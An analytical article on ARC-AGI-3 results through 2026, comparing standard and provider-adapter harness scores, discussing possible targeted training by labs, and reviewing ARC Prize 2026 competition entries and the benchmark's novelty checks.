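The foundation concludes that such harnesses' performance on familiar games "does not translate to unseen environments". Its own example doesn't quite fit this conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders had used, yet the harness transferred almost perfectly to one and failed on the other. This shows that a harness can fail to transfer, but not how often. The foundation writes that results across the set went to one extreme or the other, but it doesn't report how many games fell at each extreme.

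The 97.1% more firmly supports a different conclusion, that the format did not cause Opus 4.6's zero without the harness. The model could evidently read the grids and send legal moves.

By July, harnesses had come close to a perfect score on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema, which has a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 95.35% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% in official testing on the same games. The new figure is somewhat inflated because they reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Schema's designers could also study the public games while building it, so only the hidden games could show whether its method is as general as it sounds.

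### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Scores rose very quickly after that. The standard harness in the table is ARC Prize's minimal one, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider adapter uses the model developer's features for preserving reasoning between moves.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
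|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later models' standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without a harness name, but that score presumably came from an adapter, since the model's standard score is so much lower.

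With adapters, the leading models now score too close to 100% for the test to separate them. Their standard scores still differ, but small differences may be due to chance. If a model's scores on individual games had a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error over 55 games would be about 11 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 also helps show whether ability on the older tests carries over to new tasks. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap was still there in October, when a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% on the same two tests, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. Skill at coloured-grid puzzles did not make these models good at ARC-AGI-3's games. This fits the foundation's suspicion about practice on ARC-like puzzles. Another possible explanation is that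 the models reason well about a single puzzle but have trouble learning over hundreds of moves, especially in a harness that discards most of their reasoning.

### Two accounts of the missing 37 points

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved a long-standing mathematical problem and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model then had to work out the game again from its past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

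OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarizing older material instead of dropping it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In its September analysis, the foundation says the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares all models under the same minimal conditions, in which the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should succeed. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

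GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support OpenAI's explanation of the gap. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low one and 35.2% with private reasoning turned off. Oddly, it did better with no private reasoning than at the low setting, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the model missed many of the points because it lost its notes, not because it couldn't work out the games.

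The adapter doesn't look like a test-specific harness either. It contains no advice about games, and customers get the same features for ordinary work. A person taking the test would also remember their thoughts from a minute earlier. The 99.9% score is more relevant for predicting how Astra will behave in a product.

Astra's 99.9% is a poor basis for measuring progress, however. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement put it next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, repeated this comparison. Under the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a large improvement in two months, and the harness can't explain it.

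### What OpenAI disclosed about training

When o3-preview came out, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the model had trained on 300 ARC puzzles, but the announcement of GPT-6 Astra does not say whether that model trained on the 25 public games or on lookalike games. A footnote says that the harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but the harness is the software around the model, so the footnote does not cover training. Neither OpenAI's July article on the settings nor ARC Prize's September analysis discusses Astra's training data.

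Because the foundation runs the tests, it can keep specially prepared harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A model that had played a hundred thousand similar games during training would therefore appear on the leaderboard without any distinction from other models.

However Astra was trained, its score indicates that it can learn the rules of new games from the same studio more efficiently than most people. Because the test games were hidden, it could not have memorized the moves unless the games leaked. A leak is a slightly greater concern for GPT-6.2 Astra, because by November an OpenAI model had already completed nearly all the semi-private games through the company's own servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on those runs, but the September score is slightly less open to this concern.

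In one test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness in which it could write and run its own code. Records of its play in a maze game with guards show that it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what had happened. A model that recognised the game would have had little need to do this. But Astra could have learned the routine by practising on many other games, and the records can't show whether it did.

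Astra's efficiency can be read in the same two ways. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the human testers were new to these games, and a person who had played a thousand similar ones would also need fewer moves to learn what the keys do.

ARC Prize has the records to investigate this. It estimates the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need to complete each level, so any actions beyond that number are partly due to working out the rules. If Astra hardly explores even when a level introduces something new, that would suggest it is familiar with this kind of game. If it explores about as much as people do but uses fewer actions afterward, better planning is the more likely explanation.

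The score is much weaker evidence that Astra can handle situations that neither it nor OpenAI had anticipated. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had long argued AI systems should. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects it to work best where answers can be checked. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

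### Purpose-built systems in ARC Prize 2026

Entrants in the foundation's yearly competition openly build systems for ARC, so their scores indicate how far preparation alone can go. The 2026 competition drew 8,466 teams, nearly six times as many as the year before. According to Faisal, the foundation announced the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

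Simon Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes how one of the top-ranked systems worked and reports scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are from the public leaderboards, which rank entries on hidden tasks during the competition, so they aren't directly comparable with the winners' final scores. The ARC-AGI-3 entry ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access.

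The system runs on small hardware but uses a general open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed by removing some of its components and storing the rest at lower precision. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the model tries short batches of moves and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out.

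No model was trained on the test games. But one of the selected entries in each track used a model that had additional reinforcement learning, and the software recorded the agent's own runs for this kind of training. Some of the preparation was therefore probably specific to ARC-like tasks. Frieder attributes the scores to many choices together rather than any one component, so the additional training may have mattered a lot or very little.

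Entries from earlier in the year suggest that a good general model mattered more than ARC-specific engineering. According to ARC Prize, the three leading ARC-AGI-3 entries at the end of June all used open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters. Tufa Labs, which was first, reported that its handmade tools hurt the model's play, and that its gains came from better base models and from showing the model the board as an image. The third-place entry could generate several possible moves and choose among them, but its best run had all of that machinery switched off.

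### What specialised systems reveal about a score

If a system with no general ability can reach a certain score, that score is poor evidence of general ability in any other system. Several ARC entries help show how high such a score can be. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model that small could hardly do office work or write software. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. When they combined it with NVIDIA's winning entry from 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

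So a narrow system could match a commercial model that scored 30% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra scored 95%, well above that. The purpose-built systems that came closest to Astra's score include Frieder's, which relies on a large general model, so they don't show that narrow competence alone is enough to reach it.

ARC-AGI-3 also has a level of this kind, though less is known about it. In a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture won with 12.58% on three hidden games. It explored widely and relied on chance to find a winning sequence. The current hidden set has different games, but the result still suggests that Sol's 7.8% is weak evidence of general skill. Scores of 60% or more are stronger evidence, because no system without a general language model is known to have come close to them.

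In the competition, a compressed open model running on one graphics card scored 75.56% with the right software, more than GPT-6 Astra scored with the standard harness. Either many general models can already learn such games and need only suitable memory and tools, or the software's designers supplied part of the skill. The results from June favour the first explanation, since the leading teams did better with simpler systems. But Frieder's system is considerably more elaborate than theirs, and nobody has tested it on a task unlike ARC.

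### How much protection unlike tasks give

Making the hidden games unlike the public ones defeats the simplest kinds of preparation, such as building a harness that replays moves from the public games or training a skill that works in only one of them. Developers also get little guidance from practising on the public games. June's third-place entrant found that public scores did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. The disadvantage is that outsiders who have only the public games can't predict hidden scores either.

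The games still share a format, so some strategies work across all of them. The second-place entry in June included fixed rules for where to click when the model had no better basis for choosing. The rules favoured small, button-like shapes in rare colours and ruled out any type of object that had never responded to a click. They rely on knowledge of how people design such games rather than on the mechanics of any particular one, and a model could learn many more of them by playing similar games.

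The foundation's check for novelty doesn't prevent this. Two games failed the check if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose the shortest solution to each game has 100 lines. If the games were identical, one 100-line program would solve both, which is exactly 50% shorter than 200 lines. If they shared half their logic, the combined program would have about 150 lines, only 25% shorter, and both games would pass. The check therefore catches near copies but can miss games that have a good deal in common. The designers also reviewed every idea before building it, which may have caught some of those.

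A developer could produce many lookalike games. The foundation has published its design principles, and it checks for faulty or trivial levels with automated tools. Its designers often found inventing ideas the hardest part, and this would also slow down a developer who wanted real variety, though it might not for long now that models can invent games too. Covering the possibilities should still be harder than it was for the coloured grids, because a player has to discover the goal as well as the rule, and a long game can combine several mechanics.

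The protection has lasted less time with each version. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3-preview. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had solved 89% of it. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Faster general progress would produce this pattern, but so would developers getting better at preparing for each new version. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and the companies with the highest scores have not published the training details that could.

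A new test is most informative when it first comes out, before anyone has had time to prepare for it. Even ARC-AGI-3 allowed some opportunity to prepare, because the foundation had released three preview games eight months earlier. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 finished training before those tasks were published, so a high score for either at the launch would be hard to attribute to targeted training. A low score could mean that their success on ARC-AGI-3 had depended on practice, or that inventing something new is a different and more difficult skill. ARC Prize could help distinguish between these explanations by testing people on the same tasks and by running the models with both harnesses from the start.
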